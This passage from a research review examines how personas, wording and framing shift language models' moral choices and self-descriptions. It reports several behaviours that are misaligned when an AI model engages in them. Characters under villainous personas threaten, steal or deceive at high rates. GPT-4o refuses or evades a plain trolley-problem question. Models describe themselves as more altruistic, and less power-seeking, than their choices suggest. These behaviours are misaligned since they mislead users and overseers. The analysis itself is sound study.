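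Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and treat the 7% to 18% as a lower bound on how often the persona mattered. Their upper bound is the share of decision points at which the character followed the card at all. For GPT, this means the persona made the difference at between 17% and 86% of decision points, a range compatible with almost any view.

Two other sources of error could instead make the estimate too high. The actors ran at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs of the same prompt, both with the card, would sometimes land on different steps. The researchers argue that the coarse scale absorbs this noise. Running each decision twice with the card would show how much remains. The judge's labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators at 0.54 on what the card called for and 0.71 on what the character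 did. The annotators, who were three of the researchers, agreed with one another at only 0.51 on each, so the judge did no worse than a person, but the steps are hard to tell apart. In a sample that deliberately included many disagreements, the persona's effect was 25% by the judge's labels and 18% by the human labels.

The results by type of call are more informative than the overall rate. The table pools the six actors.

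| Step the persona calls for | Taken without the persona | Taken with it | Weaker step taken with it | Share of decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 66% | 80% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 52.9% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 4.5% |

When the persona called for crossing a line, five of the models had the character do so 79% to 87% of the time, and GPT did so 64% of the time. If post-training had left these models with almost no willingness to threaten, steal or deceive in any role, the product formula would predict very few such actions, however villainous the persona. The high rates therefore favour the character view, with GPT as a partial exception.

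The results without the persona are even harder to reconcile with a cautious Assistant behind every role. Even without a card containing instructions to do so, the models crossed a line at 66% of these points. Either the disposition is not very cautious in fiction, or the models inferred the character from the story. The second reading seems more natural, and it would mean that the persona was never fully removed.

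The evidence for a ceiling is also weaker than it looks. "Cross" is the top step of the scale, so a character whose card calls for it can depart from the card only by doing something weaker, and every departure counts as caution. Characters did something weaker in 20% of these cases. They did something stronger in 33% of the cases where the card called for "yield" and 28% of those where it called for "hold", although both were much rarer. This pattern looks more like a pull towards "press", the ordinary pursuit of a goal, than a general reluctance to act. A model disposition that favours the middle of the scale would produce it, but so would labelling errors, since mislabelling an action at either end can only move it inwards.

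### A moral questionnaire under 100 personas

Stories mix morality with plot, so a questionnaire gives a cleaner measure of how far a role moves a model's moral views. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 items cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Models rated some items from 0 to 5 for how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right, and others on the same scale for how much they agreed with a moral statement. Each of 15 models role-played 100 short persona descriptions and rated every item ten times per persona. The researchers sent each item separately, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

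They computed moral susceptibility and moral robustness. Susceptibility measures how much the ratings vary between personas. For each item, they averaged the ratings under each persona and took the standard deviation of those 100 averages, then averaged the result over the 30 items. Robustness measures how consistent the ratings are within a persona. They took the standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings, averaged it over all personas and items, and inverted that average. A model that gives the same rating each time under a given persona has very high robustness, even if its ratings differ between personas.

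Susceptibility ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so personas typically moved an item's rating by most of a point, on a scale where the largest possible standard deviation is 2.5. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, corresponding to average standard deviations between runs of 0.3 and 0.009. In every model, therefore, changing the persona moved the answers more than repeating the question did. The two measures were unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly the same rating every time it played a given persona, but its ratings changed between personas about as much as other models' ratings did.

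These results rule out the strictest form of the single-disposition view, in which the role changes only the manner of speaking, but they don't rule out a disposition that reduces every persona's effect. Testing for this would require the spread among 100 real people who match the descriptions, and Costa and colleagues report results only for models. If real people differed by 1.5 points where the models differ by 0.75, the Assistant's disposition could be moving every persona's answer halfway toward the Assistant's own.

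In all 15 models, personas moved the answers on fairness less than the questionnaire average, and in 13 they also moved the answers on harm less than that average. An Assistant trained to be fair and harmless might well keep those values in any role. However, the models already rated these items above 4 on average with no persona, which left little room for a persona to raise them, and real people may also disagree less about harm than about purity.

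Costa and colleagues suggest that pre-training determines susceptibility and post-training determines robustness. Model family (a developer's line of models) accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, and developers differ in their post-training. Family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which was not statistically significant. With only 15 models in six families, this is weak evidence that family does not matter for susceptibility. The study also did not test base models, which would be the obvious way to find out what post-training changed.

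The repeated runs cannot distinguish a product from a mixture either, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.1. At that setting, a rating that the model would favour by 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 comes up about 98% of the time, so a second peak disappears. But for five OpenAI models, the researchers also collected the probabilities of the possible ratings directly, which give nearly the whole distribution and could show whether a persona's answers have one peak or two.

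### Model and persona in a simulated social network

Another way to compare the model with the persona is to vary both and see which accounts for more of the differences in behaviour. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, using a simulated social network where AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. They gave each agent one of five open models and one of 43 personas, then rotated the assignments so that different models played the same persona in different runs. Their main measure of engagement was the number of comments an agent received per post.

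In the 24 runs that used four models at once, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variance in comments per post and the persona explained 5.6%. When the researchers tested the predictions on agents left out of the fit, the model still explained 32% and the persona explained −7%, so predicting from the persona was worse than guessing the average. Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 21 of the 24 runs.

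This supports a disposition that persists under every role less strongly than it first appears to, because engagement measures how other agents responded, whereas a moral choice is something the agent itself does. Most of the effect also came from writing style. A classifier could identify the model behind a text 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Once Roytburg and Ippolito took style and length into account, the model's identity added almost nothing to the prediction. An agent that writes about audit trails in every role may attract comments in every role, but that would not show whether it would lie about a die roll. The influence of style fits Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that chat models keep the Assistant's manner when they play someone else.

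The percentages also depend heavily on which models and personas are in the pool. With two models at a time, the model explained 10.2% of the variance and the persona 8.6%. Leaving out every run that contained GLM-4 changed those figures to 2.3% and 13.3%. The personas came from profiles on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and one was an analyst of the "agent economy". With a more varied pool, such as one with nurses, loan sharks and monks, the persona would probably explain more of the variance, especially on a moral question.

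The questionnaire results support the same conclusion. With no persona, the 15 models' average ratings for purity ranged from 0.83 to 3.52. Averaged over the models, one persona rated purity at 4.40 and another at 1.02. This gap is wider than any between models, but Costa and colleagues selected those two personas because their effects were so large.

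## The view that framing effects are mostly effects of wording

Changing the frame of a prompt also changes its words, and language models often change their answers when only the words change. A sceptic therefore wants evidence that a framing effect is larger than the effect of harmless rewording before attributing it to Maria or to the Assistant. Suppose a model gives away half of the $10 in 60% of runs under the self frame and in 45% under the participant frame. If two wordings of the self frame can also differ by 15 points, the difference between the frames may not need a theory of characters or dispositions to explain it.

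In its strongest form, the view is that models respond to the surface of a text, so changing the frame is no different from any other edit to the wording. A milder form is that frames can matter, but most of the observed effects come from other things that changed along with the frame.

### Measuring the noise floor

A model's answer can change because the model samples a different one from the same prompt, or because a paraphrase shifts the probabilities of the possible answers. The noise floor includes both kinds of variation. To measure it, an experimenter writes several paraphrases of each frame, checks that people read them as meaning the same thing, and runs each one several times.

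Extra runs reduce only the first source of noise. If s is the standard deviation of the rates across paraphrases and k is the number of paraphrases per frame, then

variance of the framing effect ≈ 2s²/k + variance from the runs

Suppose s, the standard deviation between wordings of the same frame, is 15 points. With one wording per frame and 100 runs of each, the standard error of the framing effect is about 22 points, whereas variation between runs alone would give about 7. Spreading each frame's 100 runs over ten wordings reduces the standard error to just under 10. Einwiller and colleagues used this design for the dictator game.

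The floor also has to be measured separately for each model. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, including one about stealing to pay for medical care. For each dilemma, they asked each model 30 times whether it agreed that the person "should" do it, and did the same for "should not" and two conditional versions. They converted every answer into support for the act or opposition to it, then subtracted the lowest rate of support among the four wordings from the highest. The average gap was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B.

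The average probably overstates the problem. A model that treats the theft as permissible but not required should disagree with both the "should" and "should not" wordings, but the conversion counts those two disagreements as opposite answers. Subtracting the lowest of four rates from the highest also inflates the gap, since a model that chose each answer with 50% probability would score about 0.19.

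### Rewriting 2,939 everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, compares light edits with changes in point of view. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged the rewrites, giving 129,156 judgments. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers counted a flip whenever a model's verdict on a rewrite differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original.

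Three of the rewrite types were surface edits, which removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two were point-of-view shifts. One kept the first person but removed the Reddit slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The other retold the events in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The remaining six added persuasion, such as a claim that everyone agreed with the narrator. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten texts and judged that all preserved the central conflict.

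Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasion flipped 10.8%, and point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use "noise floor" more narrowly than it is defined here, to mean how often three runs of the same post failed to agree. That rate ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one new verdict has to differ from the majority, so rerunning the original would flip fewer verdicts than these rates suggest. The 7.5% is a better estimate of the floor for light edits because it includes the effects of both rerunning and rewording.

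Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts and point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3%, a gap that is hard to reconcile with the strongest sceptical view, that a change in point of view is just another edit. In every model, point-of-view shifts flipped at least twice as many verdicts as surface edits did. About 38% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts under the surface edits but flipped under a point-of-view shift. Surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions, whereas point-of-view shifts moved them away from blaming one party and towards blaming both or neither.

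The milder form of this view is still tenable, because surface edits and point-of-view shifts differ in more than point of view. Surface edits changed at most about a tenth of the text, while point-of-view shifts could reword all of it. The shifts also replaced Reddit's abbreviations in the answer labels with plain labels such as "Not_At_Fault". The first-person rewrite made these same changes without changing who was speaking, and it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The fairest baseline for the move from first to third person is therefore 21.3%, which the third-person version exceeds by only 6 percentage points.

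The researchers also varied the evaluation protocol on a sample of 1,200 texts. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or removed the instructions and sent only the dilemma. All three protocols produced the same verdict in 35.7% of cases. That figure appears to include the version without instructions, for which GPT-4.1-mini had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. In a validation sample, these inferred verdicts matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. When every protocol asked for a verdict, all three agreed in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

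Moving the instructions into the system prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts on the original posts. This matters for any experiment that compares a role assigned in the system prompt with a prompt that has no role, as experiments on giving often do. The 22.5% isn't comparable with the 24.3%, however, because the protocol sample contained equal numbers of posts from four kinds of verdict. Verdicts that blame neither party are much less common in the full set, and they flipped 54% of the time under the rewrites, compared with 9% for verdicts that blame the other party. Experimenters should therefore measure the noise floor on the same dilemmas as the framing effect.

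### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Pulling the lever is usually called the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever much less often than o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, and concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with newer reasoning models and tried other wordings.

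The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a Yes or No. In 100 runs, GPT-4o said Yes 14 times and No 17 times, refused 21 times and gave no clear answer 48 times. When the question was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it said Yes 99 times. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered safety refusals, and that these explain the low rate of Yes answers, not a moral objection to sacrificing one person for five.

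This probably explains most of the difference, but not all of it. Even if every refusal and unclear answer were counted as a Yes, the original rate would have been 83%. Asking for advice was also not enough by itself to trigger refusals, since GPT-4o said Yes in all 100 runs when the prompt kept "Should I" and described the scenario in full. The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

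In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge, GPT-4o-mini answered Yes to "Should I" in at most 7% of runs and to "Is it morally permissible" in 92%. A person could consistently hold both opinions. But the same model also answered Yes to a trolley prompt in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of Yes and No, so its answers may not reflect opinions.

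Some answers hardly depended on the wording. GPT-4o did not endorse pushing the person in any run of the four versions, and said No at least 97% of the time. The same rewording that changed answers in the trolley case had little effect here, which counts against using the trolley result as evidence that wording decides everything.

Results also differed by date. GPT-4o's answer to the original trolley prompt was Yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same model version and settings. The difference is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who had tested one frame on the first date and another on the second could have mistaken this difference for a 16-point framing effect.

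### The labels and order of the options

Many moral experiments offer two options and ask the model to name one. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how much the presentation of the options matters. In their dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after each edit to the prompt.

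| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| The two scenarios swap places | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| A double bar separates the parts of the prompt | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |

Pure guessing would change about 50% of the answers. With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, regardless of the scenario. The last row is the closest to a change of frame, because the new question asks what is better for the model itself. This question changed about as many answers as the double bar did, which is some of the best evidence for the sceptic. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt.

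A model's preference for one label can look like a moral preference if the labels are not balanced across outcomes. In the earlier dataset that Oh and Demberg examined, the outcome that spared pets was labelled "Case 1" about three times as often as the outcome that spared humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value pets above humans.

The order of the options still affects newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and four other models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description showed a violation of one of seven moral principles, and the 21 possible pairs made up a set. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models, which removes the noise from reruns. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking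 of the principles in 26 of 30 sets. One close call among the 21 pairs can change a ranking, but some changes were large. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

The usual remedy is to present both orders and average the results. This removes the bias from the average but can hide how unstable the answers are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the individual sets it came from.

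### Confounds and controls

A change of frame often brings other changes with it, and each of them can produce a difference that looks like a framing effect.

| What else changes | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines more often in one frame, and the analysis leaves those runs out | Report refusals as an outcome, then recompute the effect counting them all as Yes and all as No |
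| Advice-giving | "Should I?" comes from a user who might act on the answer | Ask for advice in both frames or in neither |
| The question | One frame asks what is right and the other what "you" would do | Keep the same verb and the same question in every frame |
| Option order and labels | The model favours the first option or the label "(B)" | Use every order and label equally often in each frame, and report the results for each |
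| Answer format | One frame allows "it depends" and the other forces a choice | Offer the same answers in every frame |
| Position of the text | The role is in the system prompt, which is otherwise empty | Put neutral text of similar length there in the other frame |
| Date | The model's behaviour drifts between sessions | Alternate the frames within one session |

Changing the list of permitted answers can make the same model look consistent or inconsistent. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked the values of 24 models twice, once by asking which of two values matters more in the abstract and once by having the models choose in concrete dilemmas. When both tasks forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. Allowing "equal" and "depends" in the abstract questions raised it to about 0.7, because the model no longer had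 to pick a side when its preference was weak. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained.

A study can hold most of these things constant. The cake story in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* keeps the same situation, options and answer format across versions and changes little besides the grammatical person.

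### Whether the reading of the frame is the effect

The controls assume that an experimenter can separate the frame from the model's interpretation of the prompt, which may be impossible and perhaps undesirable. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, different answers are not evidence of failure. Someone who writes "Am I at fault?" may want reassurance, while someone who writes about "the main person" more likely wants a verdict. A human adviser would take this into account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly suggest that models treat narrative voice as a cue to the social context. If so, the model is answering two different questions, and we shouldn't treat the difference between its answers as noise or as evidence of a second character.

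One reason to take this seriously is that some effects have a direction that makes sense. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with prompts saying that someone believed a particular wrong answer. The models agreed with that answer more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "They believe". The first-person version also changed internal activity more, mainly in the last layers. These were factual questions, so the result shows only that models can treat a user's own opinion differently from a third party's.

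The evidence from social and moral questions is mixed. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* found a clearer pattern. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o both judged the narrator more leniently when assigned the narrator's role and more harshly when assigned the opponent's. Random sensitivity to wording would not favour whichever side the prompt assigned. In *ABHBench*, where the model has to act, the direction of the effect varies between models.

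An experimenter could test this explanation by adding a sentence to every prompt saying that the user wants an impartial verdict and no reassurance. If the model had been inferring what the user wanted, the framing effect should shrink. If the frame had led the model to adopt a different character, much of the effect should remain. If the cause was random sensitivity to wording, the size and even the direction of the effect should vary from one paraphrase to the next.

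## Whether a model's own choice follows what it calls right or what it expects of people

A language model can judge that reporting a friend's crime is right and still predict that most people would keep quiet, so its answer to "Do you report it?" could resemble either the judgment or the prediction. Comparing the three answers suits a study of framing because the story stays word for word the same and only the closing question changes.

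### Three questions about the same crime

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Jiseon Kim and colleagues wrote stories about assault, fraud and burglary at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud, for example, adds $20 to a travel expense, and the worst adds $20,000 to a department's travel budget. The offender's closeness to the witness also has four levels, from stranger to relative. Each crime has three descriptions at every level of severity, and each level of closeness has three wordings, which makes 432 stories. Each story appeared once with each of three closing questions ("Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"), for a total of 1,296 prompts.

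Six models answered Yes or No and gave a reason. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of Yes answers in each of the 16 combinations, which they call the reporting ratio. Every model's median ratio was above 0.9 for the question of whether reporting is right. The ratios for predictions about people were much lower and varied more, averaging around 0.5 across the models. The ratios for the models' own decisions averaged above 0.9, close to those for what is right. For all three questions, the ratio was higher for more severe crimes and lower when the offender was closer to the witness.

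The reasons followed the same pattern. The researchers counted moral words with a dictionary that sorts them into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Loyalty words were more common in the predictions, and the reasons for the models' own decisions resembled the reasons about what is right. The dictionary is crude. It counts "family" as a loyalty word and "fraud" as a fairness word, so a model can score on both by repeating the story. This probably exaggerates how much loyalty grows with closeness. It does not explain the difference between the questions, because they all follow the same stories. A classifier that reads whole passages gave similar results.

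An earlier workshop abstract, *Mind the Gap: LLM Actions vs. Human Social Understanding in Moral Dilemmas*, reports the same pattern with other wordings. The prompts were "Would you report it?", "Do you think I would report it?", "Would people in that position report it?" and "Would you advise them to report it?" Reporting was consistently more common when the model answered from its own standpoint, and markedly less common when it predicted what people would do. The result therefore does not depend on the slightly odd phrase "Do you report it?"

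The later study also compared the models with four human annotators on 80 of the cases. The table shows how well each model's predictions matched the annotators' judgments and the share of its answers to "Do you report it?" that were usable.

| Model | Usable answers about its own decision | Rank correlation with annotators | Average difference from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.39 |
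| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.7% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.9% | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 100% | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The researchers present the comparison as a check on the models' predictions of human behaviour, but the annotators had judged whether each case should be reported. The high correlations show that the models predict people will report the same cases the annotators thought someone should report. They do not show that the predictions are accurate. If people often fail to do what they should, the predictions could be accurate despite a large average difference from the annotators' judgments.

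DeepSeek gave usable answers to this question only 81.7% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the other two. The researchers attribute unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but those should affect all three questions alike, so some of the missing answers may be refusals, or replies that an AI does not witness crimes. They would not reverse the result. If 95% of DeepSeek's usable answers were Yes, for instance, counting every missing answer as No would still leave 78% Yes.

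### What "Do you report it?" asks

The offender may be the witness's friend or parent, but never the model's. "Do you report it?" could therefore mean either "Would you report it if you were this witness?" or "Do you report it now that you have heard about it?" Under the second reading, the model has no personal tie to the offender to weigh against the crime, so it would be unsurprising if its answer were close to its answer to "Is it right?"

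The models chose to report less often when the relationship was closer, which suggests that they gave the friendship some weight even in their own decisions. But they also favored reporting less when asked what is right, so this does not show that they put themselves in the witness's place. A better prompt would be "You see your best friend break into a house. Do you report it?"

The predictions have a different problem, because a yes-or-no answer to "Do people report it?" records only whether the model predicts that most people report. Suppose a model predicts that 55% of people would report a stranger and 45% would report a brother. It could always answer Yes about the stranger and No about the brother. The reporting ratio would then drop from 1 to 0, although the predicted rate fell by only 10 points. This may explain some of the variability in the predictions, and it also means that a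 ratio of 0.5 does not show that the model predicts half of people would report. Asking "Out of 100 people in this position, how many report it?" would give a rate.

It is also hard to tell whether the model's choice follows its moral judgment or merely agrees with it. If a model answers Yes 95% of the time to both the choice question and the moral question, the two answers will match in about 90% of cases even if they are unrelated. The informative cases are those where the model labels reporting wrong but predicts that people do it anyway, and crimes provide few of them.

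One result in the appendix comes close. The researchers ran the same prompts on four versions of OLMo, an open model. The versions came in two sizes, and each was trained either to follow instructions or to reason at length. One version had a reporting ratio of 0.58 for what is right, 0.75 for what people do and 0.60 for its own decision. Its own decision was close to its judgment of what is right, even though it predicted that people would report more. A general tendency to say that it reports crimes would not produce this pattern.

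One of the other three versions also matches the main result, with 0.99 for what is right, 0.78 for what it expected of people and 0.99 for its own decision. The other two fit less well. One gave 0.84, 0.11 and 0.53, so its own decision was 31 points below what it called right and 42 points above what it expected of people. The other gave 0.77, 0.13 and 0.61. In all four versions, the decision was closer to the moral judgment, but for some it is better described as a compromise. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* suggests that post-training may push models towards answers about what should happen. All four versions had been through post-training, so comparing them shows only that different kinds of post-training give different results.

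There are no human answers to the same three questions either. People's stated intentions can be much more generous than their conduct, as in FeldmanHall and colleagues' shock experiment. A person might well answer that reporting is right, that many people don't do it, and that she would. The models' pattern may therefore be ordinary for stated intentions.

### Helping, and whether models do as they say

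Unlike reporting a crime, helping a neighbour or a stranger usually requires the helper to give something up. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared what 24 models said about their own altruism with the choices they made in 17 short scenarios. The choices included keeping $100 or donating all of it, relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move, and swimming out to a drowning stranger or waiting for help. The models had to answer A or B. In a pilot that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, so the amount of altruism in the main experiment depends on leaving that option out.

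Each of the 24 models described itself by rating 15 statements from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, or 77.5% of the way up the scale, while the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen models described themselves as more altruistic than their choices by over 5 percentage points, which Andric calls a "virtue signaling gap".

| Model | Self-described altruism | Altruistic choices |
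|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% |

The two percentages measure different things. The first is a rescaled rating. A 6 out of 7 on "I usually encourage them to do it" becomes 83%, but it doesn't predict that 83% of the model's choices will be altruistic. The second is the share of choices that are altruistic, which depends on the scenarios the experimenter picks. Swimming out to a drowning stranger is dangerous and may be bad advice, so a model that prefers to wait for help could score lower without being selfish. With easier scenarios, the average gap of 11.9 points could disappear.

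A model that agreed with everything would also appear to describe itself as highly altruistic, because disagreement counts as altruistic for only three of the 15 statements. If it gave every statement the top rating, its average would be 5.8 after those three were reverse-scored, or 80%, slightly above the average that Andric found.

The frames also differ, though perhaps less than they seem to. The choice prompts told the model that it was advising a friend. These are observer frames because the friend is the one who helps or pays. The drowning-stranger result, for example, is about whether a model would tell a friend to swim out. Many of the self-description statements are about how the model advises users, so they at least concern the same activity. But neither part of the study shows what a model would give up itself.

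Comparing how the models rank on each measure avoids the problem of units. If self-descriptions are informative, the models that describe themselves as most altruistic should also make altruistic choices most often. The correlation between self-described altruism and altruistic choices was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With 24 models, this result is compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one.

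*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a clearer result on traits that are mostly not moral. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chat models do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. He then collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, although the ratings were consistent enough to show a moderate correlation if there had been one. The correlation for caution was among the lowest, at −0.14, and the correlation for wordiness was the highest, at 0.40.

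Contreras tested the same traits with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four possible actions, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). So a model that says it reports crimes may not be more likely than others to choose reporting in a scenario, let alone to report a crime when given an email tool. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents.

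### Answering as itself and as a typical person

Questionnaires about feelings and character show a similar difference between how models describe themselves and how they describe people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for humans. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. Models towards one end more readily claimed feelings and other inner experiences, while those towards the other tended to give socially desirable answers.

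Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, argue that this dimension combines two effects of post-training. One, which they call persona installation, gives the model a warm and contented way of describing itself. The other, attribution gating, discourages the model from claiming things about itself that seem unsafe, such as distress, loss of control or a desire for power. The researchers built a questionnaire with 24 items for each effect.

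Forty-one models answered the questionnaire under a neutral prompt and under one that asked how a typical human would respond. Scores run from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The quarter of models that reported the least distress and similar states scored 0.19 on the distress items under the neutral prompt and 0.47 when simulating a human. The quarter that reported the most rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. The first group could evidently produce the human answer but did not give it about themselves.

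Models chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second measurement, because a few of them scored low by chance. The effect is small here. The models' scores correlated at 0.93 with their scores from eight months earlier, so chance would account for a rise of roughly 0.01.

The neutral prompt may not measure how models answer "as themselves". It says "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire" and asks for a number, without saying who is answering. In another version, the researchers told the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in a language model corresponds to the human experience. The models' scores for distress and the like then correlated only 0.60 with their scores under the neutral prompt. Giving a model no role is therefore a different frame from explicitly asking it to speak for itself, at least for this questionnaire.

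#### What the base models add

Plisiecki and colleagues tested 206 open models, including 67 pairs of the same network before and after post-training. The score for warmth and contentment rose after post-training in 62 of the pairs, and the average change across all 67 was +0.20. This is good evidence that post-training creates a particular self-description, as the character view predicts for the Assistant. The score for distress and similar claims rose by only 0.04 on average, with changes in single pairs ranging from −0.39 to +0.41.

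Base models rarely answer a questionnaire properly, so the researchers restricted their output to the numbers on the scale. The released models mostly answered through their usual chat format. Differences within a pair therefore reflect the change of format as well as the training.

The researchers also measured how much more each model agreed with the distress items and similar ones when simulating a human than under the neutral prompt. The correlation between this gap and the model's score under the neutral prompt was −0.45 among base models and −0.86 among post-trained ones. They conclude that post-training turns a loose difference between self and other into a policy.

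Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the neutral answers appear on both sides. If every model gave the same answers for a typical human, a model with a lower neutral score would automatically have a larger gap, and the correlation would be exactly −1. More generally, suppose the neutral scores have a standard deviation of s across models, the simulated-human scores have a standard deviation of h, and the two have a correlation of ρ. Then

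correlation of the gap with the neutral score = (ρh − s) / √(h² + s² − 2ρhs)

In the sample of 41 models, h was about 40% of s. At that ratio, the formula would give −0.93 even if the two sets of answers were unrelated, and the observed correlations were between −0.84 and −0.94. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge this for the 41 models and rely on the levels instead, but the same arithmetic applies to −0.86. The change from −0.45 to −0.86 still shows that something differs between the groups, but the difference could just be that post-trained models agree more closely with one another about what people are like.

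The gaps in the larger sample are also smaller than the correlation might suggest. The median gap was 0.08 among base models and 0.04 among released ones, so the typical released model distinguished less between itself and people. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, however, post-training raised the gap from −0.02 to 0.37 and lowered the score for distress and similar claims from 0.47 to 0.08. Larger models tended to claim less distress after post-training, but base models showed no such relationship, so the effect may be concentrated in the models that people use most.

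#### How far the items concern morals

Most of the 24 items in the distress scale describe emotional trouble. Some concern conduct or character, including "I tend to be lazy", "I sometimes act irresponsibly" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Another is about following the rules even when nobody would find out, and disagreeing with it raises the score. The warmth scale has an item about volunteering one's time. In the original 50-model data, the models that denied distress also rejected the item about power for themselves but accepted it for a simulated human. This difference was as strong as for the emotional items.

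The difference therefore extends to some moral self-descriptions. As in the whistleblower study, the model's answers about itself are more flattering than its answers about people. But the model doesn't have to choose anything in these items, and its choices might not match its self-descriptions. For example, it might deny wanting power but take it in a scenario, or admit to laziness but report every burglary.

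### The probability of "I feel anxious"

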